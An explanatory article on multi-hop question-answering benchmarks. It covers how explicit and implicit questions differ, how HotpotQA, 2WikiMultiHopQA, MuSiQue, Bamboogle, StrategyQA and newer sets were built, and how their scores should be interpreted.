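# Explicit and Implicit Multi-Hop Question Answering: Choosing, Scoring and Interpreting the Benchmarks

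## What makes a multi-hop question explicit or implicit

Question answering systems answer questions asked in ordinary language. Today they are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a gold answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. One sentence of an encyclopedia is enough to answer many benchmark questions, but answering a multi-hop question requires combining the answers to two or more simpler questions. HotpotQA, released in 2018 and based on Wikipedia, is a widely used collection of multi-hop questions.

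In an explicit multi-hop question, the wording gives the steps, and the solver only has to carry them out. In an implicit question, the solver must first work out the steps, usually with some common sense or knowledge of the world. The distinction is less sharp than the labels suggest, but it affects which benchmark to choose, how to score the answers and how to interpret the scores.

### Hops, decompositions and the text a solver reads

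2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark of some 190,000 questions over Wikipedia, includes the question "Where was the place of death of Isabella of Bourbon's father?" To answer it, a person first finds out who Isabella's father was (Charles I, Duke of Bourbon) and then where he died (Moulins, in central France). Each of these simpler questions is a hop, or step, and the ordered list of steps is the decomposition. Later steps usually depend on earlier ones, which papers in the field show with a number sign. Here the last step is "Where did #1 die?", where #1 stands for the answer to step 1.

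*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the yes/no benchmark StrategyQA, allows two kinds of step. A retrieval step has its answer in a short piece of text, as both steps about the duke do. An operation works on earlier answers and needs no text. To decide whether Isabella outlived her father, for example, the solver would look up two dates of death and then compare them, which is an operation. Some steps mix the two. For "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?", the last recorded step is to check whether all the conditions that suit penguins are present in Miami, which requires both looking something up and testing a list.

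Papers follow different conventions for how finely to split a question into steps. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) provides decompositions of 83,978 questions from ten datasets, and its basic format gives every elementary operation its own line. In that format, "Who is the head coach of the Los Angeles Lakers?" has two steps, one that fetches the team and one that fetches its coach. Under the StrategyQA definition, the same question has one step because a single sentence of text answers it. *Break It Down* also offers a coarser format that merges such lines. Comparing hop counts from different papers therefore means little without knowing how each paper split its questions.

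Solvers also differ in where they get their facts. With retrieval, a system queries a search engine or a document collection and reads the results, often once per step, because it can't search for the duke's place of death before it has identified him. A closed-book solver relies only on what it learned in training. Other benchmarks supply passages with each question, some of which are distractors, text that the answer does not need. A paragraph on Henry IV of France would be a confusing distractor for the Isabella question, because his daughter Elisabeth, queen of Spain, was also called Isabella of Bourbon, and he died in Paris.

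Retrieval can introduce its own distractors. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that, answering closed-book, correctly named the actor who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*. It got the answer wrong when given a search result about a different actor whose first name is Jason.

### Two questions, one set of steps

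Geva and colleagues explain the explicit/implicit contrast with a matched pair of questions, "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" and "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" A solver can answer both in the same three steps, by looking up when Aristotle lived, looking up when the laptop was invented, and comparing the dates. The first question is explicit because its wording contains both lookups, one in the main clause and one in the "when" clause. The second is implicit because it doesn't mention lifetimes or inventions. The solver must realize that a man cannot use something invented long after he died before there is a reason to look up the dates. Geva and colleagues call such a plan a strategy. The plan also matters for retrieval, because a search for only "Aristotle", "use" and "laptop" may not return a page about either date.

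Implicit questions nearly always name the things to look up but leave out which property of each one matters, according to the analysis in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* (Katz, Geva and Berant, 2022). The paper gives another matched pair with the same steps, the explicit "Was Linnaeus alive when Darwin published Origin of Species?" and the implicit "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of Origin of Species?" It writes each retrieval step as a pair ⟨concept, relation⟩, where the concept is a span of words from the question and the relation is the property to fetch. For example, the StrategyQA question of whether the 40th president of the United States (Ronald Reagan) forwarded lolcats to his friends yields ⟨40th president of the United States, year of death⟩ and ⟨lolcats, year of creation⟩. The question mentions the president and lolcats, but the solver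 has to infer that the two years are needed.

The scheme fits comparison questions best. When one lookup depends on the result of another, the question may not mention the concept at all, and Katz and colleagues say only that a retrieval step can "typically" take the scheme's form. Their annotators could list up to four pairs per question, but 98.9% of the annotations had two or fewer.

### The vocabulary test

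Geva and colleagues think the distinction between explicit and implicit questions can't be defined precisely because the same thing can be said in too many ways, so they offer a rule of thumb. A question is explicit if someone can write its decomposition using only the question's own words, their inflections, and function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "which"). It is implicit if the steps need new content words, which are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives.

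Wolfson and colleagues used an earlier version of this idea, requiring crowd workers to compose each step from a word list specific to the question. One of their HotpotQA examples is about the actress who played Pearl Gallagher in a television sitcom and the year in which an animated character she voiced first appeared. The first step identifies the actress, and the next two are "Return the animated character that #1 is the voice of" and "Return the year that #2 debuted in". Apart from "return", which opens every line in their format, all the content words in these two steps already appear in the question.

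The table below applies the rule to six questions. Four come from Geva and colleagues. The bird question is from Bamboogle, a set of 125 hand-written two-hop questions. The school question is a Fermi problem, a question to which one can only estimate the answer, from Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*

| Question | Steps, in brief | New content words | Verdict |
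|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Battle of Peleliu or the Seven Days Battles last longer? | how long each battle lasted; which lasted longer | none | explicit |
| Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire? | who the female star is; whether Tom Cruise was married to #1 | none | explicit |
| What is the maximum airspeed (in km/h) of the third fastest bird? | which bird is the third fastest; the maximum airspeed of #1 | none | explicit |
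| Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries? | citizenship requirement for voting there; citizenship requirement for the presidency; whether they are the same | citizenship, requirement | implicit |
| Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery? | kind of battery; its material; the melting point of #2; whether a microwave reaches that temperature | material, temperature and others | implicit |
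| How many litres of water does a school use each week? | days in a week; students in the school; litres per student per day; multiply | student, day | implicit |

The recorded solution to the school question multiplies 7 days by 18 litres by 516 students to get 65,016 litres. The arithmetic is easy once you see that the school's water use depends on how many students it has, but the word "student" doesn't appear in the question. Kalyan and colleagues in effect applied the vocabulary test to many questions at once by counting nouns. Their real-world Fermi questions contain 3.7 nouns each on average, and the recorded facts and sub-questions add about four more. Kalyan and colleagues also state that the decomposition of a Fermi problem is not explicit in the question, unlike in HotpotQA.

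A question that the vocabulary test classifies as explicit can still be hard in ways the test does not measure. If no page ranks birds by speed, the solver of the Bamboogle question has to collect the airspeeds of many birds and sort them, which takes longer but still needs only the question's vocabulary. The question is also ambiguous, because the peregrine falcon owes its record to diving and the ranking changes if dives do not count.

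### Where the test wavers

The rule concerns what someone *could* write, so a single attempt at a decomposition cannot show that a question is implicit. Geva and colleagues class "Are sharks faster than crabs?" as explicit, with steps of the form "How fast are sharks?" If an annotator had instead written "What is the top speed of a shark?", the step would have contained two new words, and a mechanical reading of the rule would have made the question implicit. Even the model example of an explicit question, "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", qualifies only on a slightly loose reading. Its natural first step is "When did Aristotle live?", and "live" is not strictly an inflection of "alive". Anyone who automates the test has to decide how closely related two words must be to count as a match.

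A more serious problem is that one can write a decomposition that looks explicit for almost any question. For "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", Geva and colleagues mention the possibility of listing the items Aristotle used and checking whether a laptop is among them. If the first step is reworded as "What did Aristotle use?", the steps pass the vocabulary test, and the standard example of an implicit question would count as explicit. But nobody can carry out that first step, because no document lists everything Aristotle used. The rule therefore works only if the steps must also be feasible, meaning that the available text contains an answer to each of them. Crowd workers wrote infeasible steps often enough that Geva and colleagues had them name, for each step, a Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer.

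With that condition added, whether a question is explicit or implicit depends on the document collection as well as the wording. Geva and colleagues label "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" implicit, on the grounds that the solver has to reason about the Antarctic climate. But the question has the same form as the shark question. It can be broken down, in its own words, into how many watermelons grow in Texas, how many grow in Antarctica, and which number is larger. The two questions differ because an encyclopedia is likely to give speeds for sharks and crabs but unlikely to give a watermelon harvest for Antarctica. If the collection included a table of world watermelon production that listed zeros, the watermelon question would become explicit with no change in wording.

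Whether a question is implicit also does not depend on how many steps it takes. Katz and colleagues took part of their material from CREAK, a set of true/false statements that they describe as single-step. One is the claim that the comedian Aziz Ansari has never performed in front of a crowd. A single lookup of his profession is enough to judge it, but the word "profession" does not appear in the statement. Such an item is implicit without being multi-hop, and a benchmark with many of these tests whether a model can infer steps, but not whether it can combine them.

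### How often people agree

Two StrategyQA authors each labelled a random sample of 100 training questions as explicit or implicit and as single-step or multi-step. Geva and colleagues averaged the two sets of labels and found 81 questions implicit and multi-step, 14.5 explicit and multi-step, 3.5 explicit and single-step, and 1 implicit and single-step.

About 18% of the questions in StrategyQA, the best-known implicit benchmark, are explicit by its makers' judgement. Later papers tend to call the whole set implicit. *LakeQA* (2026), a question-answering benchmark over a very large data collection, describes StrategyQA as a test whose intermediate steps "are not spelled out". That is true of most of the questions, but a score on the full set also includes the explicit ones.

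The two experts' agreement on which questions were implicit was κ = 0.73. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which the labels match and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often each person uses each label. If both experts called about 82% of the questions implicit, p_e would be 0.82² + 0.18², or roughly 0.70, and a kappa of 0.73 would mean they agreed on about 92 of the 100 questions. That is good agreement for a rule of thumb, but the two experts had helped write the rule, so outsiders may not reach the same kappa. The 18% explicit share is also only approximate, because the experts disagreed on about eight questions, which is a lot compared with 18 explicit ones. For the multi-step property, kappa was 0.65. Raw agreement was higher there, around 97% by the same arithmetic, but most of it would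 be expected by chance because nearly every question was multi-step.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether people break a question into the same steps, by having two workers decompose each of 50 questions. The last step returned the same answer in all 50 pairs, and the two decompositions followed the same path in 44 (88%). Five of the other pairs used different reasoning, and in the sixth one worker had written an explicit decomposition. This agreement doesn't establish that an implicit question usually has one natural strategy, because the workers were given strong hints. They saw the correct answer and the list of facts that the question's author had in mind, which Geva and colleagues included to show the author's strategy.

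Experts answered 100 StrategyQA questions with the recorded decomposition hidden unless they chose to reveal it, which they did for 14% of the questions. Their explanations matched the recorded strategy 86% of the time. Katz and colleagues found that annotators had used more than one line of reasoning in 15% of their StrategyQA sample, 20% of their sample from CommonsenseQA 2.0 (a set of everyday yes/no questions and true/false statements) and 35% of their sample from CREAK. Each sample had only 20 examples, and the StrategyQA annotators saw the recorded decomposition. Given these figures, most StrategyQA questions probably have a dominant strategy, and perhaps one in seven has a serious alternative.

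### One strategy or several

Questions can also be classified by whether they allow more than one reasoning strategy. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, call a task explicit when it has a single reasoning strategy that the solver can infer directly from the language of the question. Implicit questions, on their account, have steps that cannot be inferred from the wording and may have several valid chains of reasoning. Kalyan and colleagues give the example of estimating how many dump trucks it takes to empty Mount Everest. One can divide the volume of the mountain by the volume of a truck, or estimate the trucks needed for Mount Rainier and multiply by the number of Rainiers that fit into Everest. Neither route is more correct, and the better one depends on what the solver knows.

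Yoran and colleagues used the distinction to sort the seven datasets on which they tested a question-answering method. The right-hand column of the table gives the average number of steps into which their language model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, broke the questions.

| Dataset | Sorted as | Example question (some shortened) | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | implicit | Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros? | 2.9 |
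| Fermi problems | implicit | How many high fives has LeBron James given/received? | 2.3 |
| QuaRTz | implicit | Will a rice field yield more or less after its owner drains it in winter? | 1.2 |
| HotpotQA | explicit | Which city is home to the musician whose debut album has the title of a 1959 Hitchcock film? | 1.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | explicit | Where did Isabella of Bourbon's father die? | 2.4 |
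| Bamboogle | explicit | What is the maximum airspeed of the third fastest bird? | 2.0 |
| FEVEROUS | explicit | Did Robert Broderip live in London all his life and write much of his music early in the 19th century? | 2.9 |

Most of the table matches what the vocabulary test predicts. The wording of the HotpotQA question gives its steps, which are to find the film, the album that shares its title, and the musician's city. QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about how one quantity changes with another, is the exception. Its chains average 1.2 steps, so the model that decomposed its questions produced a single step for most of them. These questions are implicit in the same way as the Aziz Ansari statement, and a result on QuaRTz is weak evidence about whether a system can combine steps. HotpotQA's average of 1.7 is a milder concern, since a system may be able to answer some nominally two-hop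 questions with one well-chosen query.

The two criteria can classify the same question differently. "Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire?", one of the earlier examples, is explicit by the vocabulary test. The recorded chain finds the star and then checks the marriage. Another solver could instead list the women Tom Cruise married and check whether any of them was the film's female star. Both chains are feasible and use only words from the question, so the question would not be explicit under a strict requirement for a single strategy. The same is true of many questions that join two facts about named people.

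The opposite conflict occurs in "Does a suit of armor conduct electricity?", which Kalyan and colleagues cite from the science benchmark OpenBookQA. The question allows hardly any sensible chain other than finding out what the suit is made of and then whether that material conducts. But it doesn't mention "material" or "metal", so the solver has to supply one of those words. The question therefore looks explicit by the number of strategies but is implicit by its vocabulary.

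Later that year, in their paper on irrelevant context, Yoran and colleagues defined a question as implicit when generating its steps requires common sense, and added that it may also have several possible chains. By this definition the armour question is implicit and the Tom Cruise question explicit, as they are under the vocabulary test. The vocabulary test with the feasibility rider is therefore the better tool for classifying a single question. The number of valid chains matters for marking, because a marker who compares a solver's steps with one recorded decomposition will reject sound reasoning that follows another chain.

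### The other meaning of "implicit reasoning"

Since about 2023 the phrase "implicit reasoning" has had a second technical meaning, and both meanings now appear in the same papers. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as producing intermediate steps from an input, then an answer that depends on both the input and the steps. The reasoning is explicit if the model writes out the steps before the answer, a practice known as chain of thought, and implicit if the steps exist only as internal states of the network and the model outputs only the answer. In this sense, implicitness is a property of the model's behaviour on a given occasion, whereas in the sense of Geva and colleagues it is a property of the question.

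*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that a question can be explicit even when the reasoning is implicit. Small language models were trained from scratch on facts about invented people, then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They had to answer at once, without writing any steps. The question is explicit by the vocabulary test because it states both steps, so the difficulty lay in combining them inside the model. With 500 invented people and 20 kinds of relation, 20,000 training questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy on two-hop questions. Three-hop questions needed ten times as many, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many.

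Yao and colleagues also argue that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, likewise names depth as the main bottleneck. Neither claim is about whether a model can think of comparing Aristotle's dates with the laptop's.

The survey by Li and colleagues shows how easily the two meanings of "implicit" can be confused. Its list of multi-hop benchmarks for evaluating implicit reasoning includes HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, which Yoran and colleagues classify as explicit. The list also includes StrategyQA, with a note that it focuses on implicit multi-hop reasoning. The word describes the question in that note, but the model's reasoning in the list's heading.

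A model can write out its reasoning steps or answer in a single word, whether the question is explicit or implicit. Models that reason at length in text but show the user only the answer are likely to cause further confusion. Under the definition of Li and colleagues, they reason explicitly because they generate the steps as text before answering, even if nobody outside the company reads them. To interpret a reported score on "implicit reasoning", readers therefore need to know which dataset it came from and whether the model could write anything before its answer.

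## Benchmarks that state the steps in the question

Most reported scores on explicit questions come from four sets built on Wikipedia: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a paper on search agents, still uses all four, although none is newer than 2022. Crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions, templates produced those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a program joined existing questions to make MuSiQue, and annotators wrote Bamboogle by hand. Most of the practical differences between the sets, including the text and evidence supplied with each question, come from how the questions were made.

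### Bridge questions and comparison questions

In pilot studies for *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) found that crowd workers struggled to write a sensible multi-hop question about an arbitrary group of paragraphs. They therefore looked for connected paragraphs by extracting every hyperlink from the first paragraph of each article in the English Wikipedia of October 2017. The paragraph on the band Radiohead, for example, links to the one on its singer, Thom Yorke, so a worker who sees both can ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. Yang and colleagues call this kind of question a bridge question, and Thom Yorke the bridge entity. They allowed only bridge entities from categories they had checked by hand, because links to countries or technical subjects seldom lead to a good question.

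One bridge question in HotpotQA is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament. The full decomposition is:

1. Who was the MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic? *Buddy Hield* (from the paragraph on the tournament)
2. Which team does #1 play for? *Sacramento Kings* (from the paragraph on Hield)

As with the duke's place of death, the solver has to take these steps in order, and a wrong name at step 1 leads to a wrong answer at step 2. The gold answer is also out of date. Hield left the Kings in 2022, so a system that searches today's web can answer the question correctly and still be marked wrong.

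For comparison questions, workers received two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth. "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" is about two rock bands:

1. How many members did LostAlone have? *Three* (the paragraph names Steven Battelle, Alan Williamson and Mark Gibson)
2. How many members did Guster have? *Three* (the paragraph names Adam Gardner, Ryan Miller and Brian Rosenworcel)
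3. Are #1 and #2 the same? *Yes*

Here the question names both bands, so the solver can look them up in either order or at the same time. The harder part is what follows, when the solver has to count the members and, for Guster, accept that only the founding members matter. Yang and colleagues added yes/no comparisons because a solver can sometimes choose between two names after reading about only one. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" needs only the article on Iron Maiden, whereas "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" needs both.

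The difference matters most when the solver has to find the text. In HotpotQA's distractor setting, each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which two are gold and eight come from a word-matching search for the question. In its full-wiki setting, the solver searches the first paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. On bridge questions, the exact-match score of Yang and colleagues' 2018 model fell from 43.4% in the distractor setting to 19.8% in the full-wiki setting, but on comparison questions it fell only from 48.6% to 43.9%.

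Newer systems also do better on comparison questions than on bridge questions. *ParallelSearch* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to send out several searches at once. The model matched the gold answer on 65.6% of HotpotQA's comparison questions, using about 2.1 rounds, and on 37.4% of its bridge questions, using about 3.6. Guessing explains some of that gap, because the answer to a comparison question is usually "yes", "no" or one of two names in the question. The development set has 5,918 bridge and 1,487 comparison questions, so the overall average mainly reflects the bridge questions.

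HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions, each nominally with two hops. Yang and colleagues checked 100 from the development and test sets and judged that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer in the text. Another 15 required finding something that fits multiple descriptions, such as a former Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra", rather than following a chain. Answers are short pieces of text, mostly names of people, groups and places, and about 6% are yes or no.

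Workers also marked the sentences that determine each answer, which Yang and colleagues call supporting facts. HotpotQA includes no decompositions or intermediate answers, although Wolfson and colleagues later wrote decompositions for some of its questions. The development and test sets contain only questions that Yang and colleagues' model could not answer with confidence. Both test sets are hidden behind a leaderboard, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) points out, so local evaluation uses the 7,405 development questions.

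### Questions from templates

Supporting sentences show where the facts are but not how they connect. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built 2WikiMultiHopQA to record the connection as well. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. One triple gives Summit Entertainment as the distributor of the film *La La Land*, and another gives Bernd Eichinger as the founder of Summit Entertainment. A template turns the pair into "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" They kept such a pair only if the film's Wikipedia summary mentioned the company but not the founder, and the company's summary mentioned the founder.

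Ho and colleagues call this a compositional question, and 86,979 of the 192,606 questions are of this type. Another 57,989 are comparisons, with templates adapted from HotpotQA's. The 40,160 bridge-comparison questions combine the two forms, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" Answering this takes four lookups, for the two directors and their dates of birth, and then a comparison of the dates. Papers that describe the whole set as two-hop overlook the four-lookup questions.

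The remaining 7,478 are inference questions, such as "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" They are based on 28 logical rules. The rule in this example is that the father of someone's father is that person's paternal grandfather. The solver has to look up a father twice, but the question never mentions a father. By the vocabulary test, about 4% of this explicit benchmark is therefore implicit, though only mildly, since the meaning of "grandfather" is common knowledge.

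Each question in 2WikiMultiHopQA comes with ten paragraphs, two of them gold, or four for bridge-comparison questions. The distractors describe the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, so a question about films comes with paragraphs about other films. The annotation includes the supporting sentences and the triples behind the question, which amount to a decomposition in database form. Yes/no answers make up 31.2% of the set, dates 16.9%, films 13.5% and people 11.7%. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions together make up half of the set, and nearly all of them leave only two options to guess between. A high score on 2WikiMultiHopQA is therefore less informative than the same score on a set with open answers, unless the paper breaks it down by question type.

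The automatic construction also left errors. For each triple, the program took the first sentence in the article that mentioned the object and treated it as stating the fact. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, for example, but the sentence the program found states only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues removed many such cases, then checked 100 training questions by hand and still found 8 in which the text and triple disagreed. Some questions therefore cannot be answered from the supplied paragraphs, which may be one reason why the best of three human answers reached an F1 of 91.8, compared with 98.8 on HotpotQA.

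Some papers, including Yoran and colleagues' work on meta-reasoning, wrongly credit 2WikiMultiHopQA to Welbl and colleagues (2018). Welbl and colleagues made QAngaroo, a different collection with a similar purpose, one half of which is called WikiHop. Ho and colleagues, who made 2WikiMultiHopQA, cite that work as a predecessor.

### Making each step need the one before

A question can state two steps and still be answerable in one. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) gives the example of a HotpotQA question that seems to require finding who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* (Kurt Vonnegut) and then the satirical novel for which he is best known. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without identifying the author.

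Multi-hop questions are a problem when a model can answer the last step without the earlier answers. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability *p* once it has the earlier answers. Working through all *k* steps then succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*, which is 0.41 for four steps at *p* = 0.8. If the model can also answer the last step alone with probability *r*, adding earlier steps doesn't make this shortcut any harder. A benchmark therefore rewards working through all the steps only if *r* is smaller than *p*^*k*.

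Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to keep *r* low. They started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, each paired with an answer and a paragraph. Errors in these questions would multiply when they were combined, so they dropped every question on which none of five trained models produced even one correct word. They also dropped questions with very short or very long paragraphs.

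Next they looked for pairs of questions where the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" mentions him, so together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The final answer must not appear in the first question, and the two paragraphs must differ. Because the same name can belong to different people, three automatic checks had to agree that both mentions referred to the same entity.

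The filter that follows is the core of the method. Trivedi and colleagues require that a strong trained model fail in two situations:

- when it sees a step with the previous answer blanked out, even though it has the paragraphs ("Who succeeded ___?");
- when it sees a step without any paragraphs.

Trivedi and colleagues write the conditions as *M*(*q*ᵢ^*m*ⱼ; *C*) ≠ *a*ᵢ and *M*(*q*ᵢ; ∅) ≠ *a*ᵢ, where *M* is the model, *C* is the set of paragraphs, *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are a step and its answer, and *q*ᵢ^*m*ⱼ is the step with the earlier answer *a*ⱼ masked. The model must fail to answer a step when the earlier answer is masked, and also when it has no paragraphs to read. The models were versions of Longformer, a 2020 language model that can read long texts. In practice, they counted a low average word overlap with the gold answer as failure, and applied the no-paragraph test only to questions that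 open a chain. About three quarters of the opening questions passed, but only 26.5% of the follow-up questions did.

The filter's effectiveness depends on the models it uses. Today's models remember far more facts than Longformer, so they can easily answer from memory many opening questions that Longformer could not answer without a paragraph.

The surviving pairs can be joined further, since the second question of one pair may be the first of another. Trivedi and colleagues used six arrangements with two to four steps. Some are chains, while others have branches that meet. One question asks when the business that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean lies. The solver must identify McDonald's and England in separate lookups, then find when the first McDonald's opened in England (1974). To stop models from memorising parts of questions, Trivedi and colleagues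 ensured that the development and test sets share no single-hop questions, intermediate answers or paragraphs with the training set.

Each question then receives 20 paragraphs, one gold paragraph per step and the rest distractors. The search for distractors uses the text of the single-hop questions with the intermediate answers removed, so that it doesn't simply return pages about the bridge entity. Distractors come only from the gold paragraphs of single-hop questions that passed the first filter. Each could therefore have been gold for another question, and a model can't identify the gold paragraphs by their general character.

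People wrote the questions only at this point. Seventeen crowd workers, chosen from 100 who took a qualifying round, checked whether the linked names matched and combined each set of steps into one question. They rejected about 8% of the links. The resulting dataset, MuSiQue-Ans, has 24,814 questions, of which 68% have two hops, 24% three and 8% four. The development set is harder, with 52% two-hop, 31% three-hop and 17% four-hop questions, so a drop from training to development scores need not mean overfitting.

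For the larger version, MuSiQue-Full, Trivedi and colleagues paired every question with an unanswerable twin. They chose one step at random and made sure its answer appeared in none of the 20 paragraphs. The twins have the same wording and differ only in their paragraphs. A solver has to predict whether the text is sufficient and, if it is, give the answer. It gets no credit for a pair if it gets sufficiency wrong for either twin. One of the researchers judged 50 such cases by hand and agreed with the label in 45.

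MuSiQue annotates each question's decomposition, intermediate answers and supporting paragraphs, but not the supporting sentences within those paragraphs. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) contrasts this with HotpotQA, which marks supporting sentences but does not give the steps. Researchers can therefore check a model's intermediate answers on MuSiQue and its cited sentences on HotpotQA.

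The recorded number of hops can differ from the number a person would need. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" counts as a three-hop question, whose steps are to find the city (Belfast), the part of the UK it is in (Northern Ireland) and the currency used there. Most people would go straight from Belfast to pounds sterling. The question doesn't state the middle step because the instructions encouraged workers to keep questions short and leave inferences implicit where possible.

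Other questions are hard to read because they state every step. One asks when "the people who captured Malakoff" came to "the region where Philipsburg is located". *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) repeats the criticism that many three- and four-hop questions are unnatural and hard even for people to understand, and tests only on two-hop questions. This avoids the awkward wording but also excludes the longer chains that distinguish MuSiQue.

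### Questions written by hand

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Bamboogle in 2022 in their work on the compositionality gap, where models know the individual facts but fail to combine them. According to *ParallelSearch*, annotators read random Wikipedia articles and combined two unrelated facts about the subject of each. For instance, the space probe Voyager 2, according to its article, was the first to approach Uranus and was launched on a Titan IIIE rocket. The resulting question is "What rocket was the first spacecraft that ever approached Uranus launched on?" Annotators then entered the questions into a search engine and kept only those whose highlighted answer at the top of the page was wrong.

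The 125 questions have short answers and come with no passages or decompositions. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* describes each question as requiring evidence from at least two documents, but the Voyager example doesn't fit that description. Although it takes two steps, both facts came from one article, so a solver may need only one page.

The search-engine filter is also out of date. It reflects what one engine returned in 2022, and the questions, new to the web at the time, have been online with their answers ever since. Bamboogle is also small. With 125 questions, a system that gets 65% right has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. The best method in Yoran and colleagues' comparison beat majority voting on Bamboogle by 1.5 points, which is less than two questions.

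People also wrote the questions in FRAMES, but it is larger, and some of its questions need many more than two facts. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, first had a language model write the questions. More than 30% of the questions or answers were made up, and the model did poorly at writing questions that needed more than four articles. Human annotators then wrote 824 questions, each with an answer and a list of the Wikipedia articles needed to find it. About 36% of the questions need two articles, 35% need three and 16% need four, and some need as many as 15. Krishna and colleagues removed yes/no questions so that models would not score points by guessing, and added dates ("As of August 1, 2024") to questions whose answers change. When annotators checked the set again three months after collection, the answers to 5.5% of the questions no longer held, and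 those questions were dropped.

FRAMES gives neither the steps nor their number. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having chains of 2 to 15 hops, but Krishna and colleagues counted articles, not hops. The two counts can differ a good deal. One question asks for the founding year of North America's largest country plus five years, in Roman numerals. The solver has to identify Canada, find the year 1867, add five and write 1872 as MDCCCLXXII. That takes four steps but only one or two articles. The annotation does label each question with one or more types of reasoning, such as numerical, temporal or tabular.

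Most FRAMES questions are explicit, but not all. One asks how many years earlier Punxsutawney Phil, the Pennsylvania groundhog that supposedly predicts the weather, would have had to be alive to make a prediction in the same state as the US capitol. The solver has to realise that Congress once sat in Philadelphia, which nothing in the question suggests.

### What the newer sets change

The older benchmarks have been online for years, and a model may remember their questions or the Wikipedia facts behind them. CofCA and SynthWorlds address this problem. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes CofCA as a set of questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue that people rewrote so that remembered facts no longer help. SynthWorlds (2025) has questions of two to six hops built on Wikidata, in one version about the real world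 and a mirror version about an invented one.

Comparing a model's scores on the real version and the mirror measures how much memory contributes. In *PhantomEnvironments*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which had to search for its evidence, reached an F1 of 23.6 on the real version and 15.6 on the mirror. The gap suggests that remembered facts contributed about eight points, roughly a third of the score on the real version. After training on searches in fictional worlds, the model scored 39.1 on the real version and 40.6 on the mirror.

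*MoNaCo* (2025) increases the number of steps instead. Its 1,315 questions average 14.5 words, fewer than in HotpotQA (17.5) or MuSiQue (15.7), but they come with about 90,000 intermediate questions, or 68 each, so you can't judge from a question's length how much work it takes. Many steps return lists, with 16.2 entries on average and a median of 5. The wording makes clear what to do, but a single missing entry can make the answer wrong, as it can when a solver has to find the third fastest bird without a ranking.

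None of these sets has replaced the older ones. In 2026, Kabra's group still ran HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue alongside SynthWorlds and FRAMES. This is sensible because the older sets allow comparison with earlier papers.

### Which set for which test

| Set | Questions | Hops | Answers | Text supplied | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | short text, about 6% yes/no | 10 paragraphs (2 gold), or search over all first paragraphs | supporting sentences |
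| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | 2, or 4 lookups in bridge-comparison questions | short text, 31% yes/no | 10 paragraphs (2 or 4 gold) | supporting sentences, Wikidata triples |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 24,814 | 2–4 | short text | 20 paragraphs (2–4 gold) | decomposition, intermediate answers, supporting paragraphs |
| MuSiQue-Full | twice as many | 2–4 | short text or "unanswerable" | 20 paragraphs | as above |
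| Bamboogle | 125 | 2 | short text | none | none |
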